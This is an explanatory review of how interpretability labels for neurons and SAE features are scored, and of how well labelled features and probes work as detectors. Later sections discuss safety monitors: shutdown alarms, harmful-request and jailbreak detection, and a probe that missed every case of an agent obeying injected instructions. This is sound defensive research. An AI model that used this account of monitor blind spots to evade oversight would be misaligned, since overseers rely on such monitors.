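If a unit does not activate on text that fits its label, the label may be too broad. Researchers use programs or language models to score labels because hundreds of thousands are too many to check by hand. Many of these scores barely fall when a label is far too broad, because the test texts include almost none that fit the label but leave the unit inactive.

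### Simulation scoring

The 2023 project in which OpenAI labelled GPT-2's neurons also introduced simulation scoring. A language model first writes a label for a neuron based on, according to the course notes in Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, the 20 most strongly activating texts out of 50,000. A model then gets only the label and some other texts, and predicts the neuron's activation at every token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and real activations.

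The test set for each neuron has ten excerpts, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Neurons fire rarely, so most excerpts in an entirely random test set would contain little to predict.

If the label doesn't fit the strongest firings, the predictions for the top excerpts are wrong and the score drops. Weak firings hardly affect the score, since few of them are in the test set. A label that is too broad lowers the score only if one of the ten excerpts contains an instance of the labeled concept on which the neuron doesn't fire.

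*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* gives an example of a label that is too broad but still scores well. A neuron from OpenAI's project fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" gets a high score because the word always follows "don't" or "can't" in the top excerpts and probably doesn't appear in the random ones. According to the paper, the problem is likely to get worse in larger SAEs, whose features are more specific.

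A label can also be too narrow. A blog post by the research group EleutherAI considers a feature that fires on "stop" after either "don't" or "won't", but whose label mentions only "don't". Simulation scoring is better at detecting this error, because some of the top excerpts should contain "won't stop".

Huang and colleagues calculate how easily a broad label can escape detection, using their imaginary neuron that fires on "2000" but not on "2001", the other year in its label. If a share n of excerpts contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is

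1 − (1 − n)⁵ ≈ 5n

If "2001" appears in one excerpt in 1,000, this chance is 0.5%. The label would therefore usually get a perfect score.

OpenAI found over 1,000 neurons with scores of at least 0.8, and took this to mean that the labels explained most of the neurons' "top-activating behavior". Huang and colleagues sampled 300 such neurons and tested for each kind of error separately. To test sensitivity, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the label and put each in a sentence. To test specificity, they searched a large corpus for tokens on which the neuron fired and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the label fit them.

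These tests gave a sensitivity of 64% and a specificity of 50%. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" did not fire on "Thursday" in one sentence but fired in another about Philadelphia. The tests counted any activation above zero as firing, so weak activations that simulation scoring mostly leaves out could explain part of the low specificity.

Huang and colleagues combined the two figures into F1, their harmonic mean:

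F1 = 2 × specificity × sensitivity / (specificity + sensitivity)

F1 is high only if both precision and recall are high. It averaged 0.56 for these labels and zero when the experimenters paired labels with random neurons. Its correlation with OpenAI's simulation score was −0.1, so a higher simulation score didn't indicate a better label. However, all 300 neurons had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, and a relationship might be easier to find over a wider range.

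### A half-and-half test set

Suppose a unit fires on one token in 10,000. Its label fits all of those tokens, but also 1% of the tokens on which the unit is silent. In a million tokens, the unit fires on 100 and is silent on 999,900, of which 9,999 fit the label. The unit therefore fires on 100 of the 10,099 tokens that fit its label, so its true sensitivity is about 1%.

A researcher who tests the label on 100 firings and 100 random silent tokens should expect it to fit only one of the silent tokens. Measured sensitivity is then 100/101, or 99%.

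| Measure | All tokens | Half-and-half test set |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 100% | 100% |
| Sensitivity | 1% | 99% |
| F1 | 0.02 | 0.995 |
| Correlation | 0.10 | 0.99 |

F1 and correlation both detect the bad label when computed on all tokens, but neither detects it when computed on the test set. The choice of test texts can therefore matter as much as the choice of score.

Counting each silent token in the test set 9,999 times corrects for the sampling, since each represents that many tokens in the data. The estimate then falls to the correct 1%. But the correction works only if the sample includes a silent token that fits the label. There is a 37% chance that it includes none, in which case the estimate would be 100%.

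Better labels are even harder to test this way. A label that fits just one silent token in 10,000 has a sensitivity of only 50%, because there are as many of those tokens as firings. A sample of 100 silent tokens has a 99% chance of containing none of them. Testing such a label requires text chosen to fit it, such as the text Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write.

### Patterns that a program can match

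Another solution is to make predictions with so little compute that one can run them on a lot of ordinary text. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* does this by replacing the English label with a set of word patterns, using a modified version of Neuron to Graph (N2G).

Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *N2G*, build the patterns from texts that strongly activate a neuron:

1. Find the token with the highest activation and delete everything before it. Restore the preceding tokens one at a time until the neuron has recovered at least half of its original activation.
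2. Hide each remaining token in turn to see how much the activation depends on it.
3. Replace the important tokens with likely substitutes, and measure the neuron's activation on the new texts.
4. Combine the results into a branching graph, in which unimportant tokens become wildcards.

For the neuron that fires on "don't stop", step 1 might reduce a long passage to those two words, and step 3 might add "can't stop". To make a prediction, a program works backwards through the text from a token, checking whether the words match a path through the graph.

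Foote and colleagues tested the graphs on a six-layer language model, counting a neuron as firing when its activation exceeded half its maximum. Average specificity fell from 85% in the first layer to 67% in the last, and average sensitivity fell from 74% to 45%, probably because later neurons respond to more abstract concepts. But the test texts were all among the 20 that activated each neuron most, so the results cover only the top of each neuron's activation range and provide little evidence about whether the graphs correctly predict when a neuron will not fire on ordinary text.

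*Neuron to Graph* (2023), a longer paper on the method, reports that building graphs for every neuron in a model took about 48 hours on a single graphics processor. In the first two layers, a simpler method that required a more exact match to the context had much higher sensitivity than the graphs, so many of the graphs' patterns were still too broad.

The version for SAEs uses up to 16 random firings to build each graph and another 16 to measure specificity. Since most firings are weak, random sampling covers much more of the range. One feature in GPT-2 had a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 56%, while another had 6% and 5%.

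Specificity was more than 1.5 times as high for TopK SAEs as for ordinary ReLU SAEs, and sensitivity was only slightly lower. According to the paper, this is evidence that TopK features have fewer spurious activations. However, a low score can result from the limits of N2G rather than a flaw in the feature. N2G can describe only simple patterns of words, so a feature that responded reliably to sarcasm would still score badly.

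### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues keep the English labels but ask the scoring model for a yes-or-no answer instead of an activation for every token. In detection, the model reads a label and a text and decides whether the text activates the feature. In fuzzing, the model reads a text with some tokens marked and decides whether those are the tokens that activate the feature.

Detection and fuzzing are much cheaper than simulation. With Llama 3.1 70B as the scoring model and 100 test texts per feature, scoring 100,000 features cost about $590 for detection and $680 for fuzzing, compared with $3,600 for the cheaper form of simulation. Fuzzing scores also correlated best with human ratings of the labels, at 0.69, versus 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

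The two tests are best used together. A label that names the right tokens but leaves out their context can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection. But detection doesn't penalise a label that describes the right kind of text but not the token that activates the feature.

Paulo and colleagues' half-and-half test sets measure specificity across the whole activation range because their activating texts came from every decile. The silent half has the same problem as the invented test set. According to the paper, fewer than 0.01% of contexts activate a typical SAE feature, so a label could correctly reject 99% of silent texts and still have a sensitivity of 1% or less.

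The same problem affects comparisons between ways of choosing examples for the labelling model. Paulo and colleagues showed the model 40 examples from the peak, from random firings or from all the deciles. Labels from random firings and from deciles got similar scores, and both did better on average than labels from the peak. But the peak labels were better at rejecting texts on which the unit was silent.

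An invented comparison shows why the average can be misleading. Suppose a unit fires on one text in 10,000.

| | Label from the peak | Label from the whole range |
|---|---|---|
| Firings that fit (specificity) | 70% | 85% |
| Silent texts that fit | 0.1% | 1% |
| Accuracy on a half-and-half test set | 85% | 92% |
| Sensitivity on all texts | 6.5% | 0.8% |

The label from the whole range scores higher on the test set because it fits more firings, but its sensitivity is about an eighth of the other label's. The results are therefore good evidence that drawing examples from the whole range improves specificity, especially at weak activations, but weaker evidence that it produces better labels overall.

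### Two sanity checks for metrics

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 ways of comparing a unit's activations with a label. Their first example is a "pet" unit, for which specificity doesn't penalise the label "animal" and sensitivity doesn't penalise "dog" or "cat".

Several other metrics penalise all three wrong labels. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of inputs on which the unit fires and the label fits, divided by the number on which at least one is true. AUROC is the chance that the label fits a random firing input better than a random silent one, with ties counted as half.

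| Label | F1 | IoU | Correlation | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| cat | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 0.67 | 0.50 | undefined | 0.50 |

(The correlation for "animal" is undefined because the label fits every picture, so it doesn't vary.)

"Pet" gets the best score on all four metrics here, but this unit fires on half of the pictures. To see what happens with rarer concepts, Oikarinen and colleagues take the best label for a unit and introduce errors into it in two ways. The missing labels test marks the concept as absent from a random half of the inputs that contain it. The extra labels test marks the concept as present in randomly chosen inputs that lack it, until the number of positive labels has doubled.

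A good metric should score both damaged labels lower. A metric passes if its score falls by more than 0.001, on a 0-to-1 scale, for over 90% of units in each test. Oikarinen and colleagues applied the tests to real units in image and language models, and to simulated units that matched their concepts perfectly.

For a simulated unit, removing half the labels reduces specificity to 50% and leaves sensitivity at 100%. Doubling the labels does the reverse. F1 falls from 1 to 0.67 in both cases, however rare the concept is. The extra labels test shows that other metrics depend heavily on how often the unit fires.

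| Fall in score when the labels double | Fires on 10% of inputs | 1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Correlation | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| AUROC | 0.08 | 0.008 | 0.0001 |
| Correlation, half top and half random inputs | 0.03 | 0.003 | below 0.0001 |

AUROC compares one firing input with one silent input at a time, so it doesn't depend on how many more silent inputs there are than firing ones. For the label with a true sensitivity of 1%, AUROC would be 0.995 both on all tokens and on the half-and-half test set.

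Only F1, IoU, correlation, cosine similarity and AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve) passed both tests. Specificity failed the extra labels test, and sensitivity failed the missing labels test. Accuracy, the share of inputs on which unit and label agree, failed both. However, correlation failed when half the inputs came from the unit's strongest activations, as they do in simulation scoring.

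Real mistakes aren't random, so Oikarinen and colleagues also tried replacing each concept with the next broader category in WordNet, a database of word meanings. They describe the results as essentially the same as with random labels. AUROC did better, since the score fell for 52% of units instead of 17%, but it was still far from passing.

Passing the tests doesn't guarantee that a metric is good. For example, cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction, became almost useless when the experimenters added 1 to all of a unit's activations. This change didn't affect the other metrics.

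The researchers also tested the metrics on units whose correct labels they already knew, mostly in the final layers of classifiers. They measured how consistently each metric ranked correct labels above wrong ones, where 1 is perfect and about 0 is chance. Correlation scored highest, at 0.88, but scored only 0.66 with top and random inputs. F1 and IoU each scored 0.81, and specificity alone scored 0.67.

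### What the passing metrics measure across the range

F1 and IoU need a threshold above which the unit counts as active. Oikarinen and colleagues chose the threshold that worked best for each metric on a small set of units. Both scores ignore differences in strength among the activations above the threshold. The same unit can have a high F1 when only its strongest activations count as active and a low F1 when any nonzero activation does.

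Correlation uses every activation but gives strong ones more weight. Take the earlier invented unit with 10,000 firings at an activation of 1 and 1,111 stronger ones. Suppose a label allows a model to predict all the stronger activations exactly, but the model predicts zero for the rest. The label fits only 10% of the firings, yet its correlation over a large amount of ordinary text would be

√(12,071 / 22,071) = 0.74

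where 22,071 is the sum of all the squared activations and 12,071 is the part that comes from the stronger ones. F1 would be only 0.18 if every firing counted. Correlation therefore detects both kinds of error, but a fairly high value doesn't mean that the label fits most firings.

### Separate scores for separate problems

FADE, a method Puri and colleagues introduced in 2025, gives each label four scores, partly because a single number doesn't show what is wrong with the label.

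| Score | How it works | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | A language model writes texts from the label, and the experimenters compare the unit's activations on these and on random real texts | The unit responds weakly to texts that fit the label |
| Responsiveness | A language model rates whether the concept is present in real texts from different activation levels | Texts with the concept don't activate the unit more than texts without it |
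| Purity | The same ratings | Texts without the concept activate the unit strongly |
| Faithfulness | The experimenters change the unit's activation while the model writes | The concept doesn't appear more often in the output |

Clarity mainly detects poor sensitivity. For example, the label "belt" for the "under one's belt" feature had low Clarity but high Responsiveness and Purity. A feature that responded to the word "each" but also to many unrelated words had low Clarity and low Purity.

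Clarity and Responsiveness both use the absolute value of 2 × AUROC − 1. For a unit that is only ever on or off, this equals sensitivity minus the false-alarm rate, again counting ties as half. This difference is called "informedness", and the Monarch butterfly unit scored well on it despite its many false alarms. A unit can therefore have high Responsiveness but very poor specificity if the concept is rare.

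Purity detects this better. To calculate it, one lowers the activation threshold from the maximum, multiplies each rise in sensitivity by the specificity at that threshold, and adds up the results. Suppose three texts contain the concept and one doesn't. If the text without it has the third-highest activation, Purity is (1 + 1 + 3/4)/3, or 0.92. If it has the highest, Purity is (1/2 + 2/3 + 3/4)/3, or 0.64. Errors at the peak lower the score more than errors further down. Purity also depends on the mix of texts, because the sample doesn't contain activation levels in their natural proportions.

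Puri and colleagues used FADE to check existing labels for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, written by a model trained to produce labels with high simulation scores. The 10% of labels with the highest simulation scores had only slightly better Clarity and Responsiveness than average, and worse Purity. Puri and colleagues' own labels had slightly lower Clarity but much higher Responsiveness and Purity. Training a labeller on one score seems to have improved that score at the expense of the others.

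FADE also depends on a language model's ratings. GPT-4o mini, which did most of the rating, agreed with the larger GPT-4o on 93% of the texts that GPT-4o considered unrelated to the concept. The remaining 7% were about 16,000 texts, almost as many as the 19,716 in which GPT-4o found the concept clearly present. Some of those disagreements would do no harm, because FADE discards texts rated as only partly expressing the concept.

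### Scoring in 2026

Recent studies still use different scores. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) applies N2G to features that represent whole steps of a model's reasoning, and reports precision, recall and F1. F1 was highest under the loosest of three sparsity limits. The paper attributes this to stricter limits forcing unrelated concepts into one feature.

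Liu and colleagues score NeuronScope's labels by correlation on new text, but they still write the labels from strong activations only. Kim and colleagues instead draw examples from the whole activation range.

Human evaluations of labels have mostly measured only specificity, because checking a unit's strongest examples takes much less work than searching for its misses. In 2025, Oikarinen and colleagues knew of no human study using a metric that passed both their tests. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) describes a study that does, estimating correlation from crowdworkers' ratings. It reduces the work through importance sampling, which picks the most informative inputs more often and gives those inputs lower weights to correct for this.

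The study used 180 inputs per neuron and three raters, at a cost of about $2.20 per neuron-label pair. The expected error in the correlation was still 20% to 25%. At that price, checking one label for each of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons would cost about $676,000, so human ratings are more practical for checking a sample of labels than for scoring all of them.

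## Can a labelled unit be used to detect its concept?

A labelled unit can be used to detect its concept, but this requires choosing an activation threshold above which the concept counts as present. The best threshold depends on how common the concept is and how serious false positives and false negatives are, so a good score for the label isn't enough to determine it. Classifiers trained to detect the same concepts have usually done better than SAE features, though the features have sometimes done better on new kinds of data.

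### Choosing a threshold for a "code error" alarm

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* describes a hypothetical alarm that shuts down an AI system when its "code error" feature fires. A low activation threshold would stop the system constantly, while a high one would miss real errors.

To put invented numbers on this, suppose a system writes 10,000 programs, 500 of which contain an error.

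| Alarm threshold | Alarms | Real errors | Specificity | Sensitivity | Specificity between this threshold and the next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | 2,500 | 450 | 18% | 90% | 8% |
| Above 3 | 600 | 300 | 50% | 60% | 37% |
| Above 6 | 150 | 135 | 90% | 27% | 90% |

Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a missed error. If programs at some activation level have a probability p of containing an error, sounding the alarm costs (1 − p)F on average and staying silent costs pM. The alarm is therefore worth sounding when

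p > F / (F + M)

Here p is the figure in the last column, because programs with stronger activations would set off the alarm anyway. If both mistakes are equally bad, p has to be above 50%, so the best of the three thresholds is 6. If a missed error is five times as bad as a false alarm, p has to be above 17%, and the best threshold is 3. If it is twenty times as bad, any firing should set off the alarm.

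A commenter on the post suggested that the "code error" feature could also miss an error if the model represented it through weak activations of several other features instead. The commenter also cited evidence against this from Anthropic. When Anthropic's researchers removed the feature's activation while the model processed faulty code, the model predicted the output of correct code. So the model did rely on the feature in that example, but one example isn't enough to estimate how many errors the feature misses.

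### Features against trained probes

Choosing a feature and a threshold takes some labelled examples, which one could also use to train a probe directly on the model's activity. If detection is the only aim, a probe is therefore the alternative to compare the feature with.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 yes-or-no tasks, mainly with Gemma 2 9B. The tasks ranged from spotting the phrase "living room" to guessing whether a headline had made the front page. For each task, they trained classifiers on the 16 or 128 SAE features whose activations differed most between positive and negative examples, and compared them with five kinds of classifier that used the model's activity without an SAE.

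They then imagined a practitioner who tries every available method and keeps the one with the best validation score. With plenty of data, this practitioner would choose an SAE classifier on 14 of the 113 tasks. But including SAE classifiers among the options slightly lowered the average score on the final test.

Kantamneni and colleagues expected features to help more when the data were poor, because a few meaningful features should leave less room to learn accidental patterns. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one answer as rare as 5%, and flipped up to half of the training labels. On average, features gave no advantage in any of these conditions. Features also often did worse than ordinary logistic regression on eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data, for example because they were in another language.

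Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a single, more practical task in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025). They wanted to detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B, even when it was disguised by a jailbreak (wording meant to get around a model's refusals). The training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench with harmless ones from Alpaca, both public datasets. Some harmless examples contained harmful text but only asked the model to count the words in it. For the out-of-distribution test, they used 3,850 examples from other datasets, with jailbreaks and harmless tasks that the classifiers hadn't seen.

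A linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training distribution and 0.999 on the new data. No single feature could fit the training set. About 20 features together fit it and did well on held-out data from the same distribution, but they did worse on the new data. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

The SAE had lost some of the information, which was part of the problem. When Smith and colleagues trained a probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activity, it scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the new data but almost the same on familiar data. No choice of features from that SAE could fully make up for this. They also suggest that "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, since it depends partly on the judgement of whoever labels the requests. If so, it is surprising that the probe transferred so well.

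Two studies from 2026 found similar gaps outside language models. *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026) looked for helices and strands, two common shapes in proteins, using a model that predicts protein structure. For helices, a probe had an F1 of 0.85 and the best single feature had 0.73. For strands, the figures were 0.82 and 0.51. A probe trained on all the features together recovered about 97% of the ordinary probe's F1 in the same part of the model, so the features together contained most of the information, though no single feature did.

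*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports an F1 of about 0.998 for a linear classifier on a set of ImageNet pictures, compared with 0.897 for the best combination of TopK features and 0.752 for ReLU features. The comparison is uneven because the linear classifier had more help from labelled examples. According to the paper, few false alarms on unfamiliar pictures may also only mean that a feature rarely fires on anything unfamiliar.

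### Where features did better

The results are more mixed for detecting whether a question has an answer. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, looked for this concept in Gemma 2 using 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a dataset of passages and questions. The best single features were about 80% accurate on SQuAD, and linear probes were about 90% accurate.

They then tried the same features and probes on four other datasets. Some features matched the probe on IDK, whose questions resemble SQuAD's. Features and probe both did well on equations, where the unanswerable questions contained an undefined variable. Some features did well on questions about the ages of real and invented celebrities, where the probe did badly. But the features failed on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

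When Heindrich and colleagues searched each dataset separately, they found a feature with over 80% accuracy for each one. The SAE therefore had useful features for BoolQ, but searching with SQuAD examples didn't find them. Combining features improved accuracy on SQuAD but didn't beat the best single feature on the other datasets. Probes weren't reliable either, because their accuracy on the other datasets varied considerably depending on which SQuAD examples they were trained on.

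Kantamneni and colleagues found one striking success for a single feature, which fires on ungrammatical sentences. Many of its apparent mistakes on CoLA, a standard dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, turned out to be errors in the dataset's labels. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels, and on those sentences the feature agreed with the vote more often than logistic regression did. The two had about the same accuracy over all sentences, so the feature must have done somewhat worse where CoLA's labels were right. Logistic regression could also find the mislabelled sentences.

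*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, 2024) found a slight advantage for features in detecting misuse of biology, but this may have depended on a weak baseline. The paper used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text, while Kantamneni and colleagues normally used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues used the highest activation on 60 tasks, features won 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2%. The figure fell to 8.7% when the competing probe could also use the whole text.

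The best practical result comes from Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes its system for finding names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to an AI agent. Goodfire trained its classifiers on artificial messages for privacy reasons and tested them on real ones. Classifiers that used SAE features kept more of their sensitivity on the real messages than probes on the model's activity did, and Rakuten adopted them. A small language model fine-tuned for the task did as well or better, depending on how strictly matches were counted.

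Goodfire suggests several reasons why its results differ from earlier ones. Its SAE had only about 33,000 features, which may have limited feature splitting. The task required classifying each token, and many of the messages were in Japanese. Features had no advantage on English text alone. Because the classifier combined many features, the result gives little support for choosing a single feature by its label and using it to detect the concept.

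### A wrong label, a missed case or a poor threshold

A detector can fail because the label is wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that separated places in Italy from places elsewhere with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so a search of the labels for Italy would have missed it. Another feature distinguished AI-written text from human text with a score of 0.82. It fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation, and it could tell the texts apart because the AI-written ones in that dataset more often ended with a full stop. Labelling it "AI text" would have been a mistake that only showed up on other data.

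A label can also accurately describe the text a unit fires on without describing the behaviour one wants to detect. Templeton and colleagues caution that knowing about lies is different from lying. A feature that fires on stories about liars could be correctly labelled "lying" and still give little evidence of whether the model is telling the truth.

The "living room" feature had an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 when the text was translated into French (0.5 is chance). Kantamneni and colleagues then tried the phrase in 15 other languages and found that the feature fired most strongly in English and not at all in French. Lowering the threshold can't recover the French cases because the activation is already zero. Changing the label to "living room, in English" would make it accurate, but the feature still wouldn't help someone who needed to detect the phrase in French. Absorption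 produces the same kind of miss within a single language.

The third possibility is that the unit still separates the cases fairly well, but the threshold no longer suits the data. A change in the base rate alone can cause this. If errors became five times rarer in the invented example, specificity above 3 would fall from 50% to 16%.

A detector's false-alarm rate can also change on new data. This makes detectors hard to compare, because one that flags more prompts also catches more harmful ones. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) tested probes and similar detectors of harmful requests on reworded prompts. For a fair comparison, they reset each detector's threshold so that it flagged exactly as many harmless prompts as the model itself had refused. Someone using a detector in practice can't do this without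 labelled examples of the new data.

A probe with a high AUROC can still make a poor alarm, as Gao (2026) shows in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*. One probe predicted whether an AI agent would obey malicious instructions hidden in the information it retrieved. Its AUROC was 0.922, but at a threshold meant to give a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. Two other monitors had false-alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on the test data, although they were set for 10%.

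An AUROC of 0.92 is compatible with catching nothing. If 8% of harmless cases score above every harmful case and the other 92% score below, the AUROC is 0.92. But any threshold that only 5% of harmless cases exceed is also above every harmful case. (Two of Gao's other three tests went better, with monitors that combined the model's activity with visible text catching 64% and 72% of cases at the 5% setting. The third had only 23 independent harmless examples for setting the threshold, too few to support even a 10% false-alarm limit.)

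Setting a threshold can also take dozens of examples. Suppose the threshold is the highest activation among m independent harmless examples. The chance that more than 5% of future harmless cases will exceed it is 0.95^m, so it takes 59 examples to bring this chance below 5%. This calculation holds only if the future cases come from the same distribution as the examples.

The chance of at least one false alarm grows with the number of checks. Gao calculates that a 5% false-alarm rate per check becomes 40% over ten independent checks. Likewise, a feature that fires falsely on one token in 10,000, independently each time, will do so at least once in 9.5% of 1,000-token texts and 63% of 10,000-token texts.

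### Which errors a use can tolerate

Someone exploring a dataset can use a feature that misses many instances of its concept. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best features for separating their harmful requests from harmless ones seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a classifier could have succeeded without learning anything about harm. The feature didn't have to fire on every question for them to notice this. False firings are also a limited problem here, because the researcher goes on to read the examples.

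Smith and colleagues removed such differences before training their probes, so features contributed to the probes' excellent scores. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar problems without an SAE, by running an ordinary classifier on a large body of text and checking where it responded most. But someone has to choose a concept before training a classifier, and an SAE's features can help them find one. *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* mentions features for functional parts of proteins that an existing database hadn't annotated. One participant in the discussion of *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* argues that the poor detection results matter little to someone who only wants to discover features.

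An alarm that shuts a system down automatically needs much higher specificity than one that sends cases to human reviewers, where false alarms are acceptable as long as the reviewers can keep up. For Rakuten's filter, a missed address was worse than an unnecessary deletion, so Goodfire concentrated on sensitivity.

How well a feature can rule out a behaviour depends on the threshold below which it counts as inactive. In the invented example, 5% of all programs contain an error. Among programs that don't activate the feature at all, 0.7% contain one, which is real evidence that such a program is sound. Among programs that don't set off an alarm with a threshold of 6, 3.7% contain an error, so the lack of an alarm is very weak evidence.

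More chances to detect a behaviour help only if the misses are independent. A feature with a sensitivity of 60% would miss five independent instances in a row only 1% of the time. But the "living room" feature would miss French instances no matter how many there were.

One way to check whether a labelled unit detects its concept is to measure its activations on cases where the concept is known to be present. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* suggests searching a large body of text for the exact words "Golden Gate Bridge" and plotting the feature's activations on them. If the unit is meant to serve as an alarm, showing with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 1% would require 299 independent positive cases without a miss. Even that result would cover only the kinds of cases tested, which is a serious limitation if the aim is to rule out a behaviour that nobody has seen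 yet.
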